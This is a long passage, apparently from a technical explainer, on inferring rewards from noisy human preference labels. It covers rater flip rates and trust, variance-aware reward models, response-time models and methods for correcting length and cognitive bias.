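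The benefit was smaller on HH-RLHF, which contains real rater errors at an unknown rate. With $\varepsilon$ set to 0.1, robust DPO improved a Llama model's win rate against the dataset's chosen answers by 51%, compared with 46% for plain DPO.

The proofs behind the method assume that the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is known, and in practice Chowdhury and colleagues tune it on held-out data. The labels contain some evidence about it, because flips limit how often raters can agree, even on the easiest pairs. But the limit would be the same if some raters sincerely preferred the other answer, and a developer who treated their labels as errors would erase their view.

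The corrected penalty also has no lower limit. When each pair has only one label, a flexible model can keep reducing the penalty by widening the score gap in that label's favour, even if the label is wrong. The proofs rule this out by assuming that the scores are bounded.

### A reliability for each rater

If the dataset records who gave each label, the developer can estimate reliability rater by rater. One approach gives rater $k$ a personal flip rate $\varepsilon_k$, and another a personal rationality parameter $\beta_k$. If A scores $g$ points more than B, the chance that the rater's label favours A is

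$$P_k = (1-\varepsilon_k)\,\sigma(g) + \varepsilon_k\,\sigma(-g) \qquad\text{or}\qquad P_k = \sigma(\beta_k\, g)$$

These formulas can agree on close pairs and differ widely on easy ones. The table gives the chance of choosing the better answer for two raters who perform equally well when the gap is 1:

| Score gap | Flip rate of 0.2 | β = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 64% |
| 3 | 77% | 85% |
| 6 | 80% | 97% |

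The first formula suits someone who sometimes clicks without reading. The second suits someone who reads everything but has trouble with fine distinctions.

Both can also describe a rater who reverses her labels, perhaps because she thinks 1 is the top of the scale. Her flip rate is then above 0.5, or her $\beta_k$ is negative. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe judge many pairs in which one answer is 1 point better. Ana and Ben choose the better answer 73% of the time. Chloe has the same preferences but reverses every label, so her labels favour it 27% of the time. A developer who pools the labels finds that 58% favour the better answer and infers that it is only 0.31 points better. Removing Chloe's labels corrects the estimate but wastes a third of the data. Setting her $\beta$ to −1 makes her labels as informative as Ana's.

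*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) fits the scores and each rater's $\beta_k$, which it calls trust, at the same time. The reward model starts by giving everything the same score, and all raters start with equal trust. The first update is therefore close to a majority vote, in which Ana and Ben outvote Chloe. Once the scores start to agree with Ana and Ben's labels, Chloe's labels contradict the scores and her trust falls below zero.

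### Why the labels leave the sign open

The labels from Ana, Ben and Chloe fit a second explanation equally well:

| | Labels favouring A | β if A is 1 point better | β if B is 1 point better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 73% | 1 | −1 |
| Ben | 73% | 1 | −1 |
| Chloe | 27% | −1 | 1 |

It could also be that B is the better answer, Chloe is the honest rater, and the other two reverse their labels. Only the product of $\beta_k$ and the gap enters the formula, so changing the sign of both leaves every probability the same. Collecting more labels would not resolve this. Hosseini and colleagues prove that, if comparisons link all the items and the raters overlap on enough of them, the labels determine everything except the zero point, the scale and this sign. The first two are harmless, but a model trained on scores with the wrong sign would learn to give the worst answers.

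The labels alone can't determine the sign of the fitted scores. A developer can either assume that honest raters outnumber those who reverse their labels, as Hosseini and colleagues do, or include questions with known answers. If the scores put the answer naming Jacob Zuma well above the one naming Cyril Ramaphosa, they have the wrong sign. Crowd-BT, a 2013 method that uses a separate flip rate for each rater, makes its initial estimates of the raters from such questions.

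In simulations, Hosseini and colleagues' method depended heavily on the assumption that most raters are honest. It found the right sign in all 200 runs with three honest raters and one who reversed their labels, but the wrong sign in all 200 runs with one honest rater and three who reversed theirs. Even with three honest raters, it found the right sign in only 36% of runs when the scores started at large random values instead of zero.

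Hosseini and colleagues then trained simulated robots on simulated labels. In one task, a robot arm had to sweep an object into a hole, and one of the four raters gave reversed labels. The robot succeeded about 85% of the time with their method and almost never when training treated all raters alike. The advantage was smaller when the fourth rater answered at random. In a walking task, giving each rater a separate rationality parameter also worked better than giving each a separate flip rate.

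These tests give little evidence of how often real raters reverse their labels. When the fourth rater reversed labels only a quarter or half of the time, the method mostly ignored that rater's labels instead of inverting them.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use the same formula with $\beta_k$ between −1 and 1. Their algorithm needs no questions with known answers. It alternates between estimating the raters' reliability from the scores and estimating the scores from the raters' reliability. They report that it outperformed several alternatives on real and synthetic comparisons, with large gains when many workers were spamming. They fix the zero point and scale by making the scores average zero and have a standard size, but this leaves the sign undetermined because reversed scores have the same average and size. Their method also learns one score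 for each item on a fixed list, whereas a reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared.

### Reliability as agreement with the crowd

Without known answers, a rater's estimated reliability measures how much they agree with the other raters. Suppose Ana and Ben always choose the longer response and Chloe judges the content. The fitted scores will reward length, and Chloe's $\beta$ will fall because her choices often disagree with those scores. This reduces the influence of the only rater without the length bias, so the scores favor length even more.

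Chloe's labels might also differ because she wants something else. Hosseini and colleagues warn that inverting a dissenting rater's labels could override a legitimate minority view. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit isn't neutral about such disagreements either. With unlimited labels and no constraints on the scores, it ranks answers by how often they beat a randomly drawn rival, a voting rule called the Borda count. Weighting raters by estimated reliability changes how much each vote counts.

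A single number per rater is also crude because, as Liu and colleagues note, the same person may be reliable on some prompts and not on others. A divorce lawyer may judge legal advice well and poetry badly. Some models therefore let $\beta$ vary with the type of prompt or the rater's background. The developer still has to assume that some prompts or raters share a value of $\beta$. If it could take any value on every prompt, the developer could again estimate only the product of $\beta$ and the gap from the labels.

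### A mean and a variance for each answer

Even careful raters may disagree about an answer because of its content. A blunt reply about leaving a marriage may delight some people and offend others, while a bland reply leaves everyone mildly satisfied. The Bradley–Terry model gives each reply a single score, so it can represent this disagreement only as a smaller gap between the two scores.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study models that give each answer a mean $r$ and a standard deviation $s$. The appeal of an answer on any one occasion follows a normal distribution with that mean and spread, and the rater chooses whichever answer appeals more:

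$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability.

Suppose the blunt reply has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and the bland reply has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The denominator is then 1, so raters choose the blunt reply 84% of the time. Doubling both means and both standard deviations would not change that figure. Fang and colleagues prove that no number of pairwise labels can determine this common scale.

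Swapping the two standard deviations makes no difference either, so this comparison alone can't show which reply divides people. Comparing both replies with enough others could show this, but a prompt with only two replies gives one percentage, which isn't enough to determine two means and two standard deviations. The reward model then has to rely on what it learned from similar prompts. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, a model with variances but no extra information performed about as well as an ordinary one, and its means and standard deviations were strongly correlated.

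Their solution is to add labels for single answers. Each answer gets two yes-or-no verdicts, for example whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is excellent. If the thresholds are $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the shares of "yes" verdicts converted into standard deviations, then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds for "acceptable" and "excellent" are 0 and 1. If raters call an answer at least acceptable in 84% of verdicts and excellent in 50%, then $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so its mean and standard deviation are both 1. If they call another answer at least acceptable in 98% of verdicts and excellent in 50%, its mean is also 1, but its standard deviation is only 0.5. The two answers are equally good on average, but the first is more divisive.

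Fang and colleagues tested the method on four public datasets in which several people or AI judges had compared each pair, so the disagreement was real. The table gives the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench, a standard test, after training on two of the datasets. The last row uses verdicts derived from scores given by an AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer3 |
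|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, shares of votes | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| Bradley–Terry, majority verdicts | 75.9% | 77.7% |
| Mean and variance | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| Mean and variance, with anchor labels | 80.4% | 83.8% |

On a second benchmark, the anchored model gained much less, and after training on MultiPref it did slightly worse than the first Bradley–Terry model (58.2% against 59.3%).

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from solving the variance problem. The anchor labels came from AI judges or an existing reward model, not from people, and none of the other models in the table received that information, so part of the gain may be knowledge copied from a stronger system. A fixed score from one AI judge also can't show how much people disagree about an answer, so the fitted variance may partly measure how hard the judge is to predict.

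The variance still helped in choosing among answers. Fang and colleagues picked the best of several answers by a cautious score, the mean minus some of the standard deviation, and another reward model rated these picks higher.

### Item, rater and occasion

A large variance could mean that raters disagree with each other or that each of them keeps changing her mind. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate these possibilities with a model from psychological testing:

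$$\text{label} = \text{truth} + \text{item difficulty} + \text{rater tendency} + \text{occasion}$$

Item difficulty affects everyone who labels the item, as when a sentence can be read two ways. Rater tendency stays with the person from item to item, as when someone lacks medical knowledge or is always strict. Occasion covers whatever changes from one attempt to the next, such as tiredness. For yes-or-no outcomes, the sum of these three effects determines the odds of an error.

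The developer needs particular kinds of repetition to separate the parts:

| Labels collected | What they can separate |
|---|---|
| Each item once, by one rater | Nothing |
| The same items, once each by several raters | Item difficulty from rater tendency |
| The same items, twice by one rater | Occasion from everything lasting |
| The same items, twice each by several raters | All three |

Suppose several raters score the same answers twice on a scale from 0 to 100. If one rater's scores for the same answer have a variance of 100, that variance comes from differences between occasions. If one score from each rater for the same answer gives a variance of 250, the other 150 comes from lasting differences between raters. Some of those differences affect every answer, such as a rater's strictness, and some affect only particular answers, such as a dislike of jokes about lawyers. We can separate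 these two kinds of difference if the same people score many answers.

Chew and colleagues applied the model to real labels, though not to preferences. Four people judged whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or was neutral towards another, for 500 pairs of sentences. Two months later they reassessed all the labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. Chew and colleagues counted a label as wrong if it differed from the consensus. The log-odds of a wrong label had a standard deviation of 0.74 between items, 0.30 between raters and 0.22 between the two rounds. A typical label had an 18% chance of being wrong. That chance rises to 32% for an item one standard deviation harder than average, but only to 23% for a rater one standard deviation worse.

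The figure for raters is based on only four people. The figure for rounds seems to reflect only changes that affected everyone between the first round and the second, so it probably leaves out much of how individuals wavered.

The results were very different when Chew and colleagues counted a label as an error only if the same rater later rejected it. The standard deviation was then 1.19 between raters and 0.05 between items. Compared with unambiguous items, ambiguous ones had nine times the odds of error under the first definition but about a third lower odds under the second, because raters stood by their readings of ambiguous sentences even when others disagreed. Someone has to define error before the model can attribute it to raters or items, and error is harder to define for preferences than for logic.

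The division is useful because each part calls for a different remedy. Repeating the question reduces error that varies from one occasion to the next. If item difficulty dominates, Chew and colleagues recommend clearer items and instructions. If lasting differences between raters dominate, they recommend keeping the disagreement in the data instead of reducing it to a consensus.

### Reading preference strength from response time

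Repeated labels cost money, but a rating website can record for free how long each choice took. Psychologists often describe quick choices with the drift-diffusion model. A rater's evidence starts at zero and moves randomly up and down, with a drift $v$ towards the answer she prefers. She chooses A when the evidence reaches $+a$ and B when it reaches $-a$. A strong preference gives a fast drift and so usually a quick choice. The chance of choosing A and the average decision time are

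$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{a\tanh(av)}{v}$$

where $\tanh$ is a curve that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model, with $2av$ in place of $\beta$ times the score gap. With $a = 1$ and decision times measured relative to a tie, the model predicts:

| Score gap | Chance of choosing the better answer | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
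| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

As the gap grows from 4 to 8, choices barely change but the average decision time halves, so decision time is most informative about strong preferences. As the gap grows from 0 to 1, where labels are least reliable, the average time falls by only 8%. Individual times also vary widely. For a tie, their standard deviation is 82% of the average, so a single slow choice is weak evidence of a weak preference.

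Response times can also help separate a rater's carefulness from the size of the score gap, which choices alone can't do. In this model, a more careful rater waits for more evidence before choosing. A rater with $a = 2$ and half the drift makes the same choices as one with $a = 1$, but takes four times as long. This works only if the evidence is equally noisy for both raters.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, turned the model into a training method. With $a = 1$, and with $Y$ equal to 1 for a choice of A and −1 for B, the drift is the average choice divided by the average time:

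$$v = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y]}{\mathbb{E}[T]}$$

Applying this directly requires a prediction $t$ of the average time for each pair, and a prediction 10% too high makes the drift about 9% too low. Sawarni and colleagues first fit a rough drift $v_0$ to the choices alone, then choose the final drift to minimise the average of

$$\big(Y - (T - t)\,v_0 - v\,t\big)^2$$

The middle term uses the recorded times to correct the prediction. If $t$ is 10% too high and $v_0$ is 10% too low, the final drift is off by only about 1%.

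They prove that, for linear reward models, the error of an estimate from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that adding response times makes it grow much more slowly. Adding response times also gave better results than choices alone in their tests, including one with a public dataset of about 500,000 AI-generated images. They simulated both the choices and the times with the drift-diffusion model, using an existing reward model as the true preference. The tests therefore show that the method works if people decide as the drift-diffusion model assumes, but they don't show whether raters do.

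Other work has extended the idea. Sawarni and colleagues report that the method in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) needed less data than using choices alone when an algorithm could pick the questions. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) provides estimates that also work with other models of decision-making. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) gives each rater a separate drift. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model can't adapt successfully to all new raters from their choices alone, and that response times remove this limitation if raters follow the drift-diffusion model. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites empirical research in which response times improved predictions of choices outside the data used for fitting.

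### Reading, distraction and haste

A recorded time includes reading as well as deciding. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat this extra time as constant for images, but that it may depend on the text when people compare written answers. Suppose a rater reads four words a second and deliberates for 5 seconds over a tie, but for only 2.4 seconds when the gap is 4. If the two answers in the second case are 40 words longer in total, she spends 10 more seconds reading, so her strong preference between long answers looks weaker than a tie between short ones.

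Like random flips, time not spent deciding shrinks large gaps more than small ones. If the recorded times include extra time equal to the average decision time for a tie, the simple division turns a gap of 2 into 0.86 and a gap of 4 into 1.30. Sawarni and colleagues report that their corrected method is much less sensitive to small errors in the assumed reading time, and they propose capping very long times. A cap limits the error from a ten-minute phone call but doesn't identify the eight seconds a rater spends glancing at her messages.

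Quick answers can also mislead. The model predicts that a rater will take a long time to choose between two equally polite replies to "Hello", but a rater who doesn't care may click on one immediately. A developer who treats every fast choice as a strong preference would give extra weight to non-attitudes and careless clicks. They would also overweight the choice of a rater who sees at a glance which answer is longer and picks it at once. Her speed may be good evidence that her preference is strong, but the developer can't tell from it that she chose by length.

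## Can a reward model correct for bias in what people report?

A rater who picks the longer answer at a glance may be making a mistake, or she may simply like long answers. Suppose raters choose a long answer over a short one 57% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.3. Two explanations fit equally well:

- Raters think the long answer is 0.3 points better, and its length doesn't bias them.
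- Raters think the short answer is 0.5 points better, but length adds 0.8 points to the long one.

If $g$ is the real gap and $b$ is the bias, the labels measure only the sum $g + b$. A developer can therefore pick any value of $g$ and attribute the rest to bias. More labels make the estimate of the sum more precise, but they don't help separate $g$ from $b$.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

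Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which specifies what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. For any reward function, some planner would produce the behaviour we observe. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

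Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation, and find that this favours the wrong ones. Three very simple explanations fit any rater's choices:

| What the rater wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Exactly what she picks | She always picks what she wants most |
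| The opposite of what she picks | She always picks what she wants least |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed habit |

A realistic explanation would have to specify the strength of every bias in every situation, including why an anchor seems to affect offers for chocolate more than offers for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect it to be more complex than any of these three, but they don't prove this. They prove that reversing both the wants and the planner of a realistic explanation produces another of about the same complexity. The ordinary Bradley–Terry fit is close to the explanation in the first row of the table, with random error added, because it treats every consistent tendency in people's choices as a preference.

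To choose between explanations, a developer needs to assume something about what people want or what counts as choosing well, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. For position bias, an easy one is that moving an answer from left to right doesn't make it better. The developer can then show the same pair in both orders. If $g$ is the real gap between the answers and $b$ is the position bias, the log-odds of choosing the better answer are $g + b$ when it is on the favoured side and $g - b$ when it isn't, and their average is $g$. For example, if people choose the better answer 82% of the time when it is on the favoured side and 62% when it isn't, the log-odds are about 1.5 and 0.5, so the real gap is 1 and the bias is 0.5.

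Length has no equivalent. A developer could pad an answer with extra sentences and assume they add no value, but some readers may want the extra explanation. The developer could instead use questions whose answers are known and assume raters want the correct answer.

Changing what people experience can sometimes reveal a bias that their choices alone would not. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li et al., 2026) studies users who learn by trial and error which option works best, while an observer sees their choices but not the results. Suppose a user mistakes half of all failures for successes. Options that succeed 60% and 20% of the time then seem to succeed 80% and 60% of the time. An unbiased user whose options really succeeded 80% and 60% of the time would behave the same way, so the observer could not tell the two users apart, however long they watched.

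A user with confirmation bias is different, because she discounts failures only when they contradict what she already believes. If the observer makes an option she trusts fail repeatedly, she will keep choosing it after an unbiased user would have given it up. Biechy and colleagues prove that the observer can tell the two apart almost perfectly by forcing enough failures, if the user starts out confident enough. The test can't detect a user who overlooks some successes but recognises every failure, because she sees the forced failures just as an unbiased user does. It also requires deliberately giving people bad results.

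### How accurate the model of the human must be

A developer willing to make assumptions can build a bias into the model of how people choose. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested how much this helps, using simulated people because nobody can observe a real person's true reward function. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism, and tried to infer each simulated person's rewards from a series of actions.

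When the inference used the correct model of the irrationality, irrational people could reveal more about their preferences than rational ones. This happened at some strength for every kind of irrationality except one based on loss aversion. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whichever one she had, so her behaviour provided only 0.004 of the 1.386 units of information needed to identify it. A driver who planned three steps ahead provided 0.696, because she would swerve off the road to overtake only if she cared enough about speed.

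Random error in preference labels can help for the same reason. If raters always chose the better answer, a developer would learn which answer was better but not by how much. From a split of 73% to 27%, the developer can infer a gap of 1, if the Bradley–Terry formula is right and $\beta$ is known.

Using the wrong model of people's bias can seriously distort inferences about their preferences. When Chan and colleagues treated systematically biased people as merely noisy, their inferences were sometimes worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept their initial guess. Modelling the right type of bias at the wrong strength still often worked better than assuming noise.

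Subtracting an estimated bias improves the result only if the estimate is in the same direction as the true bias and less than twice its size. In the length example, the true bias is 0.8 points, and the short answer is actually 0.5 points better. A developer who subtracts 0.5 will correctly conclude that the short answer is better, but will underestimate the difference at 0.2 points. A developer who subtracts 1.8 will conclude that it is 1.5 points better, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected result.

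Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a slightly wrong model of a person can, in the worst case, lead to a very wrong inferred reward. For any dataset of actions on a continuous scale, they construct a person who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model, but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. The construction is contrived, because this person has to deviate from the model at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data.

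Under stricter conditions, the expected squared error in the reward parameters $\theta$ is at most proportional to the error in the model:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

$\tilde\theta$ is the inferred reward and $\theta^*$ is the true reward. $D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between how people choose and how the model predicts they will choose. The constant $c$ measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values. It must be positive everywhere, a condition called strong log-concavity.

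Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters add half a point to the longer one and so choose it 62% of the time. The reward model predicts an even split for equally good answers, so $D$ is only 0.03. If the developer considers only gaps of up to half a point, $c$ is 0.235 under the Bradley–Terry formula, and the inferred gap can be off by at most 0.51. The actual error is 0.5. If gaps of up to 3 points are possible, $c$ falls to 0.045 and the bound rises to about 1.2, so a small $D$ does not guarantee that the inferred gap is accurate.

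Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and inferred where the landing pad was from their play. The inferred location became more accurate as the researchers moved their assumed model of the players closer to one that imitated them. But in their proofs they assume that a correct model of the human would reveal the true reward. They don't address how anyone would know that the model was correct, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raise.

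The model can also be wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who notices only the more expensive of two packs of peanuts, because its packaging is flashy. A robot that assumes she compared both will infer that she prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

Some errors about which options a person had cancel out on average, provided that the robot leaves options out as often as it adds them. Suppose the person would pick the same option from the real set and from the set the robot assumes. If the robot does worse because it wrongly leaves certain options out, it does better by the same amount in the mirror-image case, where it wrongly adds them. Neither kind of mistake is harmless by itself. In the tests, leaving options out tended to make the robot overconfident,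 and adding them tended to make it underconfident. The worst results came when the person could not choose the best option and each set contained options missing from the other, which could lead the robot to learn the opposite of the true reward.

This problem affects comparisons of AI answers less because both answers are on the screen. But a rater who reads only the first paragraph of each answer has not compared the full texts that the reward model will score.

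### Using an AI judge to lower β

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each label its own rationality parameter. An AI judge first estimates the probability $D_f$ that the recorded choice reflects a cognitive bias. A formula then turns this probability into $\beta$:

$$\beta = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D_f)\big)$$

In this formula, $\theta$ is a threshold and $k$ sets how abruptly $\beta$ falls around it. In the larger of their two experiments, $\theta$ was 0.4 and $k$ was 30, so a label with a 30% chance of bias got a $\beta$ of 0.95 and a label with a 50% chance got 0.05. They then trained a reward model on the labels with these values and used it to train a language model.

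The penalty for each label is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The slope of $\log\sigma(x)$ is $1 - \sigma(x)$, so by the chain rule each label pushes $\Delta$ upwards with a strength of

$$\beta\,\big(1 - \sigma(\beta\Delta)\big)$$

| Current gap Δ | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.409 | 0.027 |
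| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.091 | 0.023 |

A lower $\beta$ usually weakens the push but never reverses it, so a biased label still moves the scores towards the biased choice. When the chosen answer is already well ahead, a moderately low $\beta$ can even strengthen the push, because under the formula a choice by an unreliable rater implies a larger gap.

The correction must therefore come from other labels. Suppose three labels favour a biased answer and one favours the correct answer. If every label has a $\beta$ of 1, the correct answer ends up scoring 1.1 points below the biased one. It also scores lower with any other shared value of $\beta$, because the biased labels outnumber the correct one. If the biased labels have a $\beta$ of 0.05 and the correct label has a $\beta$ of 0.95, the correct answer scores about 2.5 points higher than the biased one.

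Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to trigger known biases. One is the Linda problem, in which people read about a socially concerned philosophy graduate and often judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Horter and colleagues generated the labels themselves instead of collecting them from people. For each question, they usually generated three labels for the biased answer and one for the correct answer.

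The larger dataset, CogBias, covered 29 biases. The language model answered 42.4% of its test questions correctly before this training. The table gives the results afterwards:

| Biased labels per correct label | β fixed at 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Setting $\beta$ at random, or fixing it at a lower value, did not prevent the collapse when biased labels outnumbered unbiased ones three to one. On a smaller dataset of 205 questions, the method also did better than a fixed $\beta$, at 49% against about 10%. But the test set had only 21 questions, so the method's advantage over the untrained model there could have been due to chance.

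The judge has to assess the choice as well as the question. When Horter and colleagues lowered $\beta$ more for questions that were more likely to trigger bias, regardless of which answer the label favoured, accuracy on the smaller dataset was 9.4%, about the same as with a fixed $\beta$. This is expected because lowering $\beta$ equally for all four labels leaves the biased ones in the majority.

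The extra information needed to correct for bias comes from the judge and from known answers. For CogBias, the judge was a small language model that was systematically wrong about some biases. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the ones it got wrong and reverse its scores on them. They also chose $k$ and $\theta$ using questions with known answers. After calibration, the judge picked out the biased answer in 82% of pairs.

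The results depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, the method raised the share of correct answers by more than 80 percentage points compared with a fixed $\beta$. For the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues note that even these poor judgments did not make the results worse. But the fixed-$\beta$ model was right less than 2% of the time overall, so the results could hardly have been worse.

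A judge that correctly flags bias can still produce the wrong score gap. In the earlier example of two answers of different lengths, 57% of raters choose the long one although they think the short one is 0.5 points better. If the judge correctly flags length bias and gives labels favoring the long answer a $\beta$ of 0.05 and the others 0.95, the fitted scores put the short answer about 3.4 points ahead, almost seven times the real gap. Subtracting the 0.8-point bias would give the right gap, but the developer would have to know the size of the bias. An exaggerated gap does little harm on questions with one correct answer, but it matters when a developer has to balance brevity against other qualities.

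### Removing a named feature

Another approach is to remove the effect of a feature such as length from the scores after training. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares three ways of doing this. The simplest subtracts 0.001 points per character, so an extra 500 characters lowers a score by half a point. The second uses regression to estimate how scores vary with length, and subtracts the estimated effect. The third, the paper's own method, finds the neurons in the reward model whose activity tracks any of five features, including length, bold text and exclamation marks. It then holds those neurons at their typical values.

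They tested the methods on RM-Bench, which includes pairs where the better answer has the more elaborate style and pairs where it has the plainer one. The table shows how often one 7-billion-parameter reward model ranked the pairs correctly:

| | Better answer more elaborate | Better answer plainer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Penalty per character | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
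| Regression on length | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Fixed neurons | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Regression seems to have replaced one bias with its opposite, since the reward model now did much better when the better answer was plain. Its overall accuracy did not change. The neuron method avoided this trade-off but barely changed this reward model's accuracy. On a smaller reward model, it raised accuracy by about 2 points on pairs where the better answer was plainer. It also gave modest improvements when Shinoda and colleagues used the larger reward model's scores to train a language model.

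*SteerRM* (2026) similarly suppresses style features inside the reward model. It reports an average gain of 7.3 points on the harder pairs across six reward models, with no loss in overall performance. RM-Bench's overall score is an average across its groups of pairs, so if that score stays the same, accuracy must fall in another group.

Even methods built to remove length bias may leave most of it in place. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a method that reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.533 to 0.468, the lowest of any method tested. Longer answers are sometimes better, so a method that removed the whole correlation would also remove whatever part of it reflects real quality.

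Older methods have the same difficulty. ODIN, from 2024, trains a reward model to produce separate scores for quality and length, then discards the length score. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) points out that such methods generally handle one bias at a time and need researchers to name it first. Naming the feature also introduces the normative assumption, because the developer has decided that raters should not value it.

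### Modelling how people decide

A developer could instead try to learn the shortcuts that each rater uses. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, model choices in two steps. A person first simplifies each feature of an option, for example by treating the number of dependents as "none" or "some". The person then combines the simplified features and compares the totals:

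$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i h_i(a_i) - \sum_i h_i(b_i)\Big)$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two options' values on feature $i$, and $h_i$ is the rule the person applies to that feature. The ordinary weighted sum is the special case where each $h_i$ multiplies the feature by a fixed weight. A fuller version lets the rule for one feature depend on another feature.

Cousins and colleagues fitted the model separately to each participant's choices in the kidney study. It predicted 90% of choices correctly in both parts of the study, compared with 90% and 89% for ordinary logistic regression. Its main advantage is that it shows the rules. For one participant, having one dependent rather than none mattered much more than having two rather than one, and the years of life a patient would gain mattered only if the patient had no dependents.

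The fitted rules don't show whether the participant was making a mistake. A participant who treats one dependent almost the same as two could be taking a shortcut to save effort, or could hold the considered view that what matters is whether the patient has any dependents. Both explanations predict the same choices. The model is also easier to apply to patients described by four or five listed features than to AI answers, where someone first has to decide which features to measure.

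### Who decides what counts as a bias

Cousins and colleagues describe their axioms as partly prescriptive. One is that the order of two options should not affect the choice, and hardly anyone would object to treating such an effect as an error. People disagree about whether other influences should count as errors.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that it is paternalistic to let an AI system overrule what people explicitly chose. They respond that they do so only where long-running psychological experiments have found that people choose less rationally. This defence works well for the Linda problem, because anyone who accepts the rules of probability has to accept that the usual answer is wrong. It is weaker for framing and anchoring, where experiments can show that a person's answers conflict but not which answer to keep.

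Asking people which of their own choices were irrational does not fully solve the problem either, because their answers are also self-reports, with some of the same weaknesses. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky of the Allais paradox, in which many people choose between gambles in a way that breaks a standard axiom of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that judgments of rationality differ between cultures, and that people's judgments of their own values change with the order of the questions.

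Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to ask whether responses are preferences before combining them. But someone also has to decide what counts as a preference, and the researchers' own classification of PRISM scores relied on what they thought a person could plausibly care about. Sugden would object more fundamentally that if people have no true preferences beneath their inconsistent choices, a developer who "corrects" a label is replacing the rater's answer with what the developer thinks she should want.

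Suppose a rater prefers a reassuring reply about leaving a marriage to a franker one. A developer that counts reassurance as flattery would lower the $\beta$ on her label. She might object that the person needed reassurance, and her choices could not show which of them is right. The developer can at least publish the features it treats as biases, so that raters and users can dispute the list.

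## Can better questions or AI judges reduce the error?

A developer who can't correct a bias after collecting labels may still be able to reduce it during collection by changing the question, training the raters, asking several people, or replacing people with AI judges. Several of these changes reduce one error but add another.

### Asking how much better one answer is

If raters say how strongly they prefer an answer, the developer can give strong preferences more weight than slight ones. This helps only if stronger preferences are more reliable. Raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

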